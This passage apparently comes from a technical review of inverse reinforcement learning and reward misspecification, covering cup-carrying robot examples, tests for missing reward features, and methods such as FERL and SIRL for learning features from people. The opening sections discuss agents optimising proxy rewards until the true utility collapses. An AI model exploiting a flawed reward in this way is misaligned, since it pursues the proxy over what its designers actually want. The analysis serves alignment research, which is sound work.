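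| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for the person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best state for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A proxy reward can appear to work at first and then fail. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 paper, tested trained agents for a related pattern. It describes nine flawed rewards in four environments, and with some of them the true reward dropped suddenly as the agents became more capable.

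A second theorem gives two conditions under which utility ends up below any given level. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met. If the first condition fails, some proxy can be optimised in a way that keeps returning to states with acceptable utility.

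These are strong assumptions for a robot with a cup. Person exposure can't exceed the number of steps, so the loss on a short trip is limited. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* was mostly positive but included a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The first theorem requires weaker assumptions, and its mechanism seems plausible wherever a robot can save time or effort by neglecting something its reward omits.

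Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, though this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the proxy. Inverse reward design instead treats a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the training environments.

### Wrong features or a wrong model of the demonstrator

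A learner that has every feature it needs can still infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the true reward. Skalse and Abate worked out which of these mistakes each standard model can tolerate in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

| The learner's model | Mistakes that leave the ranking of all policies correct | Mistakes that leave the best policies correct |
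|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | No simple description |
| Optimal | None | None |

Using the wrong β is a mild mistake because it only rescales the reward and leaves the best route unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling for demonstrators who earn a bonus for varied behaviour.

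None of the three models guarantees that a learner with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities will even identify the best policy. Skalse and Abate found this surprising for the discount factor, since researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features preserves the tolerances in the table and can add others. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. When a feature that matters is missing, the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, so it does not satisfy the restriction.

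A missing feature can make a consistent demonstrator look erratic. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard learner infers that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose the wrong treatment 25% of the time. At β = 1, it would assign B a reward about 1.1 higher than A's for every patient, including those who need A.

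Benac and colleagues developed a method that measures how much missing information could account for such apparent mistakes. It fits an ordinary reward, holds it fixed, and then searches for the smallest patient-specific adjustments to the reward that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. They applied the method to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure and hid different amounts of the data from the learner.

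| What the learner could see | Actions predicted by the ordinary reward | Average size of the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 13.6 |
| All recorded features | 63.2% | 5.6 |

Hiding the informative features made the same doctors look less competent, while hiding the uninformative ones made little difference. With the adjustments, accuracy rose to about 90% in all three cases. This is weak evidence that information is missing, because the method can adjust up to 120 numbers for each stay in intensive care. The size of the adjustments is better evidence, but the method assumes that the doctors are nearly optimal, so it would also count a real mistake as missing information.

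The reverse confusion happens when a learner infers a preference that doesn't exist because its model of the demonstrator is wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

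In one simulation, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal square, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward. Not every such error does harm, and in the study's randomised tests the median loss was zero for every type of mistake about the available options. The worst type occurred when the person's actual options and the robot's version of them each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's version. In the most extreme case, the person's choice would be the worst, judged by the true reward, of the options the robot assumes were available. Because the robot also assumes that people choose well, it would update strongly towards the opposite reward.

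The learner in the cup example could make the same mistake. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't mind carrying coffee past people but hasn't noticed route C. They avoid A because of the laptop and choose B, which for them is as good as D. A learner that has no feature for person exposure and assumes they also considered C again infers that w₁ ≥ 0. Its features are complete this time, because the demonstrator doesn't mind passing people, but it is wrong about which routes they considered. The observed behaviour and the inferred weights are the same as in the earlier case, where the learner was right about the options but lacked a feature that mattered.

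A learner can predict behavior well and still infer the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a small error in how it represents the person's plan could bring it below 99%. A learner that selects models by predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong reward.

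## Testing whether the features can explain the behaviour

A fitting method returns weights even if its features leave out something the demonstrator cares about. The learner can detect the omission only if it allows that none of its weight vectors may be right. The variance test of Merker and colleagues can't detect such omissions.

### Inferring β along with the weights

Designers usually fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it from the demonstrations, together with the weights. If the features can express what a person wants, the person's behaviour will look nearly optimal under some weights, and the learner will infer a high β for those weights. Otherwise, the behaviour will usually look erratic under all weights, and β will be low for all of them.

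The learner starts with a probability for every pair of w and β, and updates it after each demonstration:

new probability of (w, β) ∝ P(demonstration | w, β) × old probability of (w, β)

The middle term is the Boltzmann-rational model. We can infer only the product of β and the weights from behaviour, so Bobu and colleagues require every weight vector to have length 1. The cup demonstrator's weights of (−1, −1, −1) with β = 1 become (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58) with β = 1.73.

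The learner finds the most probable β for each weight vector. If all of these values are below a threshold, none of the weight vectors explains the behaviour, and the robot can stop and ask for help or ignore the input. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

The model's denominator is a sum over all possible trajectories, which a computer can't calculate for a robot arm. The researchers instead summed over 1,500 trajectories, each optimised by a planner for a random weight vector. They admit that this has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice. They also considered only nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 weight vectors. Each weight was 0, 0.5 or 1 before scaling, so none could have the wrong sign.

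### Demonstrations with and without the right feature

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with three demonstrations of their cup-moving task, using its efficiency, table and laptop features.

| Demonstration | Most probable weights | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computed path, optimal for staying close to the table | Table only | The highest value available |
| A person's attempt at the same thing | Table only, but less certain | Moderately high |
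| Computed path, optimal for staying away from the person's body | None stands out | The lowest values |

The third demonstration was as perfect as the first. Its β was low only because the learner had no feature for distance from the body.

The researchers then collected demonstrations from 12 people. When they asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations individually gave a high β for the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 lowered the most probable β from 100 to about 1. A threshold chosen for single, careful demonstrations could therefore raise a false alarm on a mixed group. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, β was low for all weights, as it should have been.

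The test was less reliable in two other cases. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, so the learner inferred, with a high β, that they were avoiding the laptop. Others took a more direct path that ignored the laptop, and β was low for them. Pooling all the demonstrations lowered the learner's confidence in the laptop explanation but didn't rule it out.

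In the other case the feature was in the set, but people didn't behave as its definition implied. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best path drops to the table at once and then moves along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration of this kind didn't clearly identify the table feature, but all 12 together did.

### When the person pushes the robot

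People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. Updating every pair of w and β is too slow for these corrections, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β first.

1. Compute how the push changes the planned trajectory and its feature totals.
2. Find the smallest push u* that would have produced the same totals.
3. Compare it with the actual push u: β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort.
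4. Convert β into a probability that the learner's features explain the push.
5. Move the weights in the direction that the push implies, but less if it is probably unexplained.

Somebody who wants the cup lower will push it straight down. A sideways push that also lowers the cup slightly is an inefficient way to lower it, so it probably had another purpose. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the push has a squared size of 10. Then β is 7 if the smallest push that would lower the cup by the same amount has a squared size of 9.5, and 0.39 if that smallest push has a squared size of 1.

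For step 4, the researchers told 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. Pushes aimed at features outside the learner's set still noticeably changed the features inside it. A learner that updates on every push would therefore change weights the person did not want to change.

Another 12 people then corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. For each problem, the learner had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. The study compared this learner with one that kept β fixed.

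| | Feature in the set | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.999) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted didn't differ significantly. This is plausible, because a robot that discounts a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing from it but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

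### Why probabilities over the weights are not enough

Ordinary Bayesian inference compares the learner's explanations only with one another. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) show how this can fail in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, where a person steers a robot arm and the robot helps by guessing the goal. When the operator headed for a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, the probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to nearly 1. They also estimate β separately for each goal, based on how much worse the operator's path is than the best path to that goal, and β stayed low for all the listed goals.

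Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people and a simulated arm. When the task was missing from the robot's list of goals, a robot that helped only when β was high led to less error and required less effort than one that helped according to its distance from the predicted goal. When the goal was on the list, the two did about equally well. They warn that a very noisy operator pursuing a listed goal could look like somebody pursuing a new one.

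A low β can also mean that a feature exists but no longer works. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that learned a laptop feature while the laptop was in one place. If somebody moves the laptop and then pushes the arm away from it, the feature can't explain the push. The robot recomputes the feature totals as if the push had happened at the laptop's old position. In a simulated example, the laptop total changed from 20.1 to 18.6, while the vase total stayed at zero. The laptop feature explained the push, so the robot needed to move it instead of adding a new feature.

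If no feature explains the push even after this shift, the method treats a feature as missing. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time. The designer also has to tune the threshold for β in advance. A hand-designed feature would need this check if it used fixed coordinates for the laptop, but not if it read the laptop's current position.

### Checking the probability of the demonstrations

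A simpler check is to calculate the highest probability that any weights give to the demonstrations. Suppose the cup's designer leaves out person exposure and the demonstrator shows route B ten times. B and D then have the same features, so they are equally probable and B's probability can't exceed 1/2. Getting close to 1/2 requires a large positive weight on length. If the designer rules out positive weights on length because longer routes are worse, C is at least as probable as B, since it is one step shorter and its other features are the same. B's probability then can't exceed 1/3.

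| Features and routes | Limit for one B | Limit for ten B's |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 1 | 1 |
| No person exposure | 1/2 | 0.001 |
| No person exposure, length known to be bad | 1/3 | 0.00002 |
| No person exposure, no route D | 1 | 1 |
| No person exposure, no route D, length known to be bad | 1/2 | 0.001 |

This example also shows the problem with comparing explanations only with one another. Suppose the learner starts by assigning equal probability to two explanations, that the person likes long routes or that they dislike laptops, and assumes that the person chooses almost perfectly. After ten B's, it will assign 98% probability to the person liking long routes, even though the demonstrations have a probability of only 0.001 under that explanation.

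The alarm based on β would fail here. Under the weights (0, −1), which penalise only laptop exposure, raising β from zero towards infinity raises B's probability from 1/4 towards 1/3, because the person avoids the laptop every time. The most probable β is therefore the highest one available. A high β shows that the behaviour is nearly the best under some weights, but those weights may rate other behaviour just as highly.

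### How a missing feature can go unnoticed

The likelihood check can also fail, as the table's fourth row shows. If route D doesn't exist, B is the longest route, so a positive weight on length explains the choice perfectly. The same happens if D exists but is missing from the learner's list of routes, which could easily occur when a computer samples the list.

A sign constraint exposes the problem. If the designer rules out a positive weight on length, B can't be more probable than C, so ten B's in a row are very unlikely. The non-negative penalties that Bobu and colleagues used probably helped their test in the same way. But observing such unlikely choices shows only that the features, the signs or the model of the person must be wrong. Somebody who enjoys walking would also make these choices, and then the error would be in the sign.

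The near-perfect fit with all three features is weaker evidence than it looks. With three weights and four routes, the learner can find weights that make any given route the best, so it could have explained ten demonstrations of A, C or D equally well. It can also match any mixture of the four routes exactly. The fit would be just as good if the person were avoiding a wet floor on route A. Sign constraints restore some of the test's power. If all three weights have to be non-positive, D's probability can't exceed 1/3, so the fit would be poor for a person who kept choosing D.

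The more rewards the features can express, the more likely it is that one of those rewards explains the demonstrations by accident. Bobu and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their method. A designer who adds features to be safe therefore needs more varied demonstrations to find out whether a feature is still missing.

### Telling a missing feature from noise

A low probability doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. A noisy demonstrator with β = 1 and the true weights takes all four routes, so even the correct model typically gives ten of their demonstrations a probability of about 0.00004, which is lower than the 0.001 that indicated a missing feature above. The designer needs a baseline that allows for noise, such as a model that sets each route's probability to the fraction of demonstrations in which the person took it.

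In the earlier set of 100 noisy demonstrations, the person takes B 57 times and D once, but the best fit without person exposure predicts 29 of each. A model that uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities makes the data more than 10^15 times as probable as this fit does. With ten demonstrations in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 30. The frequency model has one more free parameter than the two-feature fit, so a small advantage would be weak evidence against that fit.

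In this example, with weights of length 1, β falls from 1.73 to 0.34 when the feature is missing, and to 0.08 if the designer also requires both weights to be non-positive. But a person five times as noisy would have a β of about 0.35 even with a complete set of features. The pattern of errors is a better way to tell a missing feature from noise. If length and laptop exposure were all that mattered, a noisy person would take B and D about equally often, but this person takes B 57 times as often as D.

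Such a pattern can still have another cause. For example, the person may have overlooked routes that the learner assumes they considered. Freedman and colleagues note that the opposite mistake, leaving out routes the person did consider, is easy to detect, because the person then makes a choice that the learner's model treats as impossible. More generally, Skalse and Abate note that human behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. With enough data, a strict test will therefore reject even a complete set of features, so the designer should look at how large and how systematic the errors are.

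### Held-out demonstrations and changing weights

Designers often test a model by fitting it to some demonstrations and predicting others. Held-out demonstrations from the same room may contain the same coincidence as the fitted ones. Without route D, a learner that lacks the person-exposure feature still predicts further choices of B perfectly.

Holding out a whole setting is a harder test. In the room discussed earlier, the person chose X, which had three steps and one above a laptop, over Y, which had nine steps and no laptop. The two-feature learner's maximum-margin weights from the first room, (1, 0), give X a probability of only 0.25%.

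This failure doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a learner with all three features, fitted only to choices of B, may also predict Y. The designer can tell the two cases apart by refitting to both rooms together. With three features, some weights make both choices nearly certain. With two, no weights give one choice of B and one of X a joint probability above about 0.32, so ten of each have a joint probability of at most about 0.00001. Here the designer can detect the missing feature from the second room, even without route D or a sign constraint.

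Such a conflict may also arise because the weights differ between settings. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a stove, which a robot should avoid only when it is hot. The weight on distance from the stove changes even though the person's concern for safety stays the same.

Suppose the person in the cup example takes B ten times with a full cup and A ten times with an empty one, because an empty cup can't damage a laptop. All three features are in the set. A single weight vector can at best make A and B equally probable, which gives the 20 demonstrations a probability of about one in a million. Separate weights for full and empty cups make each choice nearly certain. Strictly speaking, the learner still lacks a feature for laptop exposure with a full cup, but the designer now knows that the missing feature depends on whether the cup is full.

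Fitting each room separately can also hide the fact that the features omit something the person cares about. The two-feature learner could fit the behaviour in both rooms with weights that imply the person likes long walks in one and dislikes them in the other. A designer who knows that longer walks are worse can reject this explanation.

### Checks that don't depend on the chosen features

Some choices are inconsistent with any fixed reward. If a person who always takes route B over routes A and C switches to C when A is blocked, no feature of the routes themselves can explain the change, because B and C are both still available. Economists have a general test for such inconsistencies, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes as a way to check whether an agent maximises any utility function. By Afriat's theorem,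 choices under a series of budgets fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy a condition that rules out certain cycles of preference. The theorem assumes that more of every good is better. Without that assumption, a constant utility function would explain all choices, just as a reward of zero does in IRL.

Data from several people allow another check. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) learn many people's rewards at once by assuming that the logarithms of their choice probabilities are combinations of a few shared patterns. They point out that this assumption can be tested against data because it concerns observable choices rather than unobservable rewards.

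A designer could adapt this idea to the cup. For each person, the designer would divide B's probability by the probability of each of the other three routes, take the logarithms, and put the three results in a row of a table. If people care only about length and laptop exposure, every row is a weighted sum of the same two patterns. A third pattern would mean that people also differ in something else. This evidence is weaker in tasks with many steps, where planning can add patterns even when the reward is linear, as Tran and colleagues note.

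A person who sees the robot do something wrong can also correct it in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives a language model the current features and a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and asks it to judge, yes or no, whether the features capture the correction. It also checks for features that are irrelevant or too specific, such as distance to a laptop when the person means all electronics. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, the robot's reward after the resulting edits averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal. These scores depend on the edits as well as the diagnosis. The language model relies on common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, which a designer is especially likely to have left out.

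## Getting a new feature from a person

When no feature weights can explain a person's push, the robot can tell that a feature is probably missing, but not which one. The person usually knows, and *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way for them to teach it to the robot.

In FERL, the robot asks a person for feature traces, which are movements along which the missing feature's value steadily falls. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's arm directly above the laptop and then moves the arm away until the distance feels safe. The robot could ask for more demonstrations of the task instead, but a demonstration mixes the missing feature with everything else the person cares about.

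The whole procedure has five steps.

1. The person pushes the arm. If the estimated β is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot pauses.
2. The person gives several feature traces.
3. The learner trains a neural network to compute the new feature from the raw state.
4. The learner adds the feature to its set with a weight of zero.
5. The learner returns to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new trajectory.

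To give a trace, a person only needs to know which direction means less of the feature. They could label states with numbers instead, but the network would need a great many labels, and people are bad at putting precise numbers on their preferences. The traces should start from different places and go in different directions, since repeating a trace adds no new information.

### From traces to a feature

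The network takes a raw description of the state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, and returns a number φ(s). The model's probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / ( exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) )

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for a choice between two options, with feature values in place of rewards. Within a trace, the earlier of any two states should have the higher value, so every pair is a training example. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the later experiments, contains 465 pairs. Training lowers the loss

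L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

Because the model is probabilistic, an occasional wobble in the wrong direction does little harm.

These pairs don't link one trace to another. The values could fall from 10 to 9 along one trace and from 3 to 0 along another. FERL therefore assumes that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. For every pair of starting states, and every pair of final states, it adds the loss

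L_equal = −Σ [ log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s) ]

which is smallest when both probabilities are 1/2. Ten traces of average length contain 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 of these equal pairs, so the researchers repeat the equal pairs and multiply their loss by ten.

Finally, the learner rescales the network's output using the lowest and highest values in the training data. Without this step, the size of a feature's weight would depend on the arbitrary scale of the network's output.

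The traces show the order of the states but give little information about the shape of the penalty. If a person's only trace has three states, at distances of 0, 1 and 3 from the laptop, the loss is lowest when the middle state's value is exactly halfway between the other two, whatever its distance. A capped penalty with a radius of 3 would put that value two-thirds of the way up. Someone who moves slowly near the laptop records more states there, which tends to make the learned penalty steeper in that area.

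### Refitting the weights after a push

Suppose the cup's learner has the right weights on length and laptop exposure, −1 each, but no feature for the person. The robot takes route C, and the person pushes it onto route B. The only change in the learner's features is one extra step. After the traces, the learner also has person exposure, with a weight of zero, and applies the rule

new weights = old weights + α × (totals of the corrected route − totals of the planned route)

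where α is the step size. The difference between B and C is (1, 0, −2). Bobu and colleagues change only the weight of the feature that differs most, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. With α = 0.5, the weight on person exposure becomes −1, and B becomes the best route.

If the learner had updated every weight, the weight on length would have moved from −1 to −0.5, even though the person accepted the longer route only to avoid someone. The size of the new weight also depends on α, so a single push is better evidence of the weight's sign than of its size.

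### Comparison with learning from raw states

A learner could train a neural network to compute the whole reward from the raw state, without separate features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) compared FERL with one such method, deep maximum entropy IRL, which fits the network to demonstrations.

They first checked whether an expert could teach individual features to a real robot arm with seven joints. The features included height above the table, distance from a laptop, and a penalty for passing close to a person, which extended further in front of the person than to the side. Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features. The hardest feature penalised the space above two objects and, less strongly, the space between them. The network learned only the rough shape of this feature from 27 position coordinates,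 but picked up the details when given just the nine relevant ones.

The choice of inputs also mattered for the other features. When the network received both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained it on one or the other. An automatic rule chose the right set about 85% of the time. With FERL, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for the feature, but somebody still has to choose the network's inputs.

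The researchers then compared the learned rewards with the true ones at 10,000 random arm positions. In some tests one feature was missing, and in others the learner started with no features.

| Missing features | Who gave the traces | Data for FERL | Data for the deep method | Variation in error due to the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Expert | Up to 10 traces, plus pushes | Up to 10 demonstrations | 36% |
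| One | Beginners | 10 traces, plus an expert's pushes | An expert's demonstrations | 40% |
| All (one to three) | Expert | Up to 10 traces per feature, plus 1 to 3 demonstrations | Up to 10 to 30 demonstrations | 22% |
| All (one to three) | Beginners | 10 traces per feature, plus an expert's demonstrations | An expert's demonstrations | No significant difference |

The last column gives partial eta squared, an effect size calculated from the paper's F statistics. It is the share of the variation in error associated with the choice of method, after allowing for differences between tasks and amounts of data. FERL had the smaller error in the first three rows. Its demonstrations and traces together also contained fewer recorded states than the deep method's demonstrations.

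FERL did better partly because traces visit states that good demonstrations avoid. A person showing the robot how to keep a cup away from a laptop rarely moves the cup directly above it. The test also suited FERL because the true rewards were weighted sums of the features the expert taught. When the true reward depended only on height above the table, the deep method eventually performed as well as FERL.

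The effect on the robot's behaviour was much smaller. With one feature missing, the choice of method accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the planned trajectories' scores under the true reward, though the difference was statistically significant. A reward can be badly wrong without changing the robot's behaviour much if the errors are in places the robot would never go.

### What beginners could teach

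The beginners were 12 people aged 18 to 30, all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to move a simulated arm. After practising on one feature for ten minutes, each person gave ten traces for each of three other features. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network's output was, and their errors did not differ statistically significantly from the experts' (p = 0.096).

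A single feature of this quality was enough to beat the deep method, even though that method had an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. When the learner had to build the whole reward from beginners' features, the advantage disappeared. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the mouse, which several participants complained about and which makes distances in three dimensions hard to judge. The result also suggests that it is safer to use FERL to fill a gap in a hand-designed set of features than to replace the set.

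The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. The study didn't test whether people could work out for themselves what had bothered them about the robot's behaviour, which they would have to do in real use.

A badly taught feature can make the reward worse, so the robot needs a way to reject it. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the enlarged feature set explains the original push, or showing the person a picture of the learned feature. Participants who taught well were more confident before they saw such pictures, so a person's doubts may also be a useful warning.

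### Where traces are hard to give

Some features have no obvious starting point. A person may want the robot's movements to feel comfortable but not know which arm position is least comfortable. Limits that apply suddenly, such as a line the cup must not cross, are also awkward because the feature doesn't fall gradually. Informative traces are harder to think of for slowing down near objects than for keeping away from them.

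For other features, no steady path leads from the highest value to the lowest. The person can then say that a trace starts or ends partway through the range, for example at 30%. The expert needed this option to teach the feature for the space between two objects.

The network also can't use a trace to learn about something that its inputs don't record. If the person avoids route A because of a wet patch on the floor, the robot can learn from traces where the patch is. But if none of the inputs measures wetness, the robot will keep avoiding the spot after the floor has dried.

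### Choosing which feature to teach

A person using FERL picks a feature after seeing the robot make a mistake. Haug and colleagues instead consider a teacher who knows the true reward and can choose which feature to teach next. Their algorithm uses teaching risk, which measures how much of the true reward the learner's features miss.

1. For every feature that the teacher could teach, compute the teaching risk that would remain afterwards.
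2. Teach the feature that leaves the lowest risk.
3. Let the learner match the demonstrations again with its enlarged set, and repeat.

The teacher has to choose features from a fixed list, such as the sensors an engineer could install. Without this restriction, the best choice would always be the true reward itself, because that single feature lowers the risk to zero.

Suppose the cup's learner can measure only length, and the teacher demonstrates route B.

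| Feature taught | Teaching risk afterwards | Routes that match B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | B and D |
| Laptop exposure | 0.58 | B and D |
| Person exposure | 0.58 | B |
| Sum of laptop and person exposure | 0 | B |

If a sensor for the sum of laptop exposure and person exposure were available, the algorithm would choose it. The sum lowers the teaching risk to zero only because the demonstrator dislikes both kinds of exposure equally. Without that sensor, laptop exposure and person exposure lower the risk by the same amount, although only person exposure stops the robot from taking route D. Teaching risk depends on the true weights and the learner's features, but not on which routes exist.

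A teacher could avoid this problem by simulating the learner with each candidate feature and teaching the one that leads to the best behaviour. Haug and colleagues compared this approach with minimising teaching risk on 100 random grids. Each grid had 100 true features, and the learner could see only some combinations of them. The teacher chose from 70 random features. Minimising teaching risk did consistently better than teaching features at random, and nearly as well as simulating the learner. Simulation took far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. On a smaller grid with a few very good regions and a few obstacles, the risk-based teacher usually taught one of these regions or obstacles first.

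All the teachers in these experiments were programs. A real teacher would need to know the true weights and exactly what the learner can already detect. An engineer might know what a robot's sensors measure, but someone at home with a coffee-carrying robot probably doesn't. That person may spend time teaching the robot about laptops when it lacks a feature for people.

### Other ways to ask

Traces are one kind of input that can help a robot improve its features. The alternatives differ in how much work and knowledge of the problem they require from a person.

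| Input | What the person must know | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | What is missing, and how to move towards less of it | About 10 movements per feature |
| Similarity judgements | Which two of three trajectories are most alike | 100 questions each for 10 people |
| Comparisons | Which of two trajectories they prefer | 100 questions each |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | Whether the robot failed, and whether a suggested cause should matter | One demonstration and one answer per failure |
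| Corrections in words | How to describe what was wrong | One sentence per correction, plus demonstrations for the weights |

### Judging which trajectories are similar

People may notice that two movements are alike without being able to list the features that make them so. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training brings the lists of similar trajectories closer together. If the person pairs trajectories 1 and 2 and leaves out trajectory 3, the loss is

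max( d(1,2) − d(1,3) + m, 0 ) + max( d(1,2) − d(2,3) + m, 0 )

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the odd one out is further from both of the others than they are from each other, by at least m.

People are supposed to judge similarity by what matters in general, not by what they want today, so that one set of features can serve many people and tasks. This is difficult, as the cup's routes show. Someone who counts all three totals equally would pair B with C, because the squared distance between them is 5, while A is 13 from B and 14 from C. But someone who cares most about the sitter might pair A with B, because neither route goes near anyone. In the user study, some participants found it hard to weigh one feature against another.

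For a simulated arm whose trajectories consist of 2,037 numbers, the method learned no useful features from 100 answers. With 1,000 answers, it predicted new preferences better than every alternative, including networks that learned their features from preferences.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each, and the learner pooled their answers. It recovered the two features that mattered, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, about twice as accurately as an untrained network. Predictions of each person's preferences improved less (p = 0.025). They also improved for people whose similarity answers the learner had not used (p = 0.043), so a manufacturer could collect the answers once and reuse them for new customers. Each new customer would still have to teach the robot their own preferences, which took another 100 questions in the study.

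Participants also found that two trajectories could look similar from one angle and different from another. The main drawback for a designer is that the learned numbers have no names. Nobody can say in advance that a higher fourth number is bad, for example, so known-sign constraints no longer apply.

### Learning a feature from preferences

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) kept the hand-designed features and added one learned feature to cover what they missed. The four hand-designed features for the simulated car were staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding another car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about which of two trajectories they preferred. A small network then learned a fifth feature from the same answers, and the learner adjusted all the weights at the same time.

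On 75 further questions, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the four original features already predicted best. A second learned feature added little. The best trajectories for almost all the drivers were nearly identical with only the original features, and they differed more with the learned feature.

This method requires the least understanding from people, since they never need to know that a feature is missing. But the learned feature is hard to interpret. For one driver, it combined heading, distance from the other car, and a preference for the space to that car's left. For some drivers, it favoured turning right, and the weight on the original heading feature was large enough to cancel this out. The weights alone would therefore give a misleading picture of what those drivers wanted.

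The network's inputs again limited what it could learn. They included the distance to the other car but not its direction, so the feature treated being in front of that car the same as being behind it. After Katz and colleagues added an input that distinguished the two, the feature showed that one driver preferred to be in front.

The questions may have limited it too. The learner chose all 100 using only the original features, so some differences that a new feature could explain may never have come up.

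### Showing what would have made the robot succeed

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* deals with the opposite problem, a robot that reacts to something irrelevant. The robot might fetch a ceramic mug correctly but fail with a glass one. The method shows the person a counterfactual demonstration, in which a small change to the scene makes the robot succeed. The person then says whether the changed detail, the mug's material, should matter. If it shouldn't, the method makes copies of the person's demonstration with other materials and retrains the robot on them.

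People find it hard to diagnose such failures without help. In a pilot study, none of five participants identified the relevant properties better than chance after watching the robot fail. In the main study, 20 people identified the cause significantly more often when they also saw a counterfactual. The gain was largest in the environment with the most possible causes, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours. When the property did matter for the task, participants correctly said so 79% of the time.

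Participants in the pilot had to guess what had confused the robot, so the result doesn't mean that people can't say what they care about. FERL instead relies on people knowing their own reasons for a push, which seems more realistic.

The method searches a known list of properties, so it can't supply a feature that nobody has thought of. It also needs software that can edit each property in an image. It retrains a policy directly, without inferring a reward, so a designer who wants a linear reward could use its answers only to decide which features to drop.

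### Describing the missing feature in words

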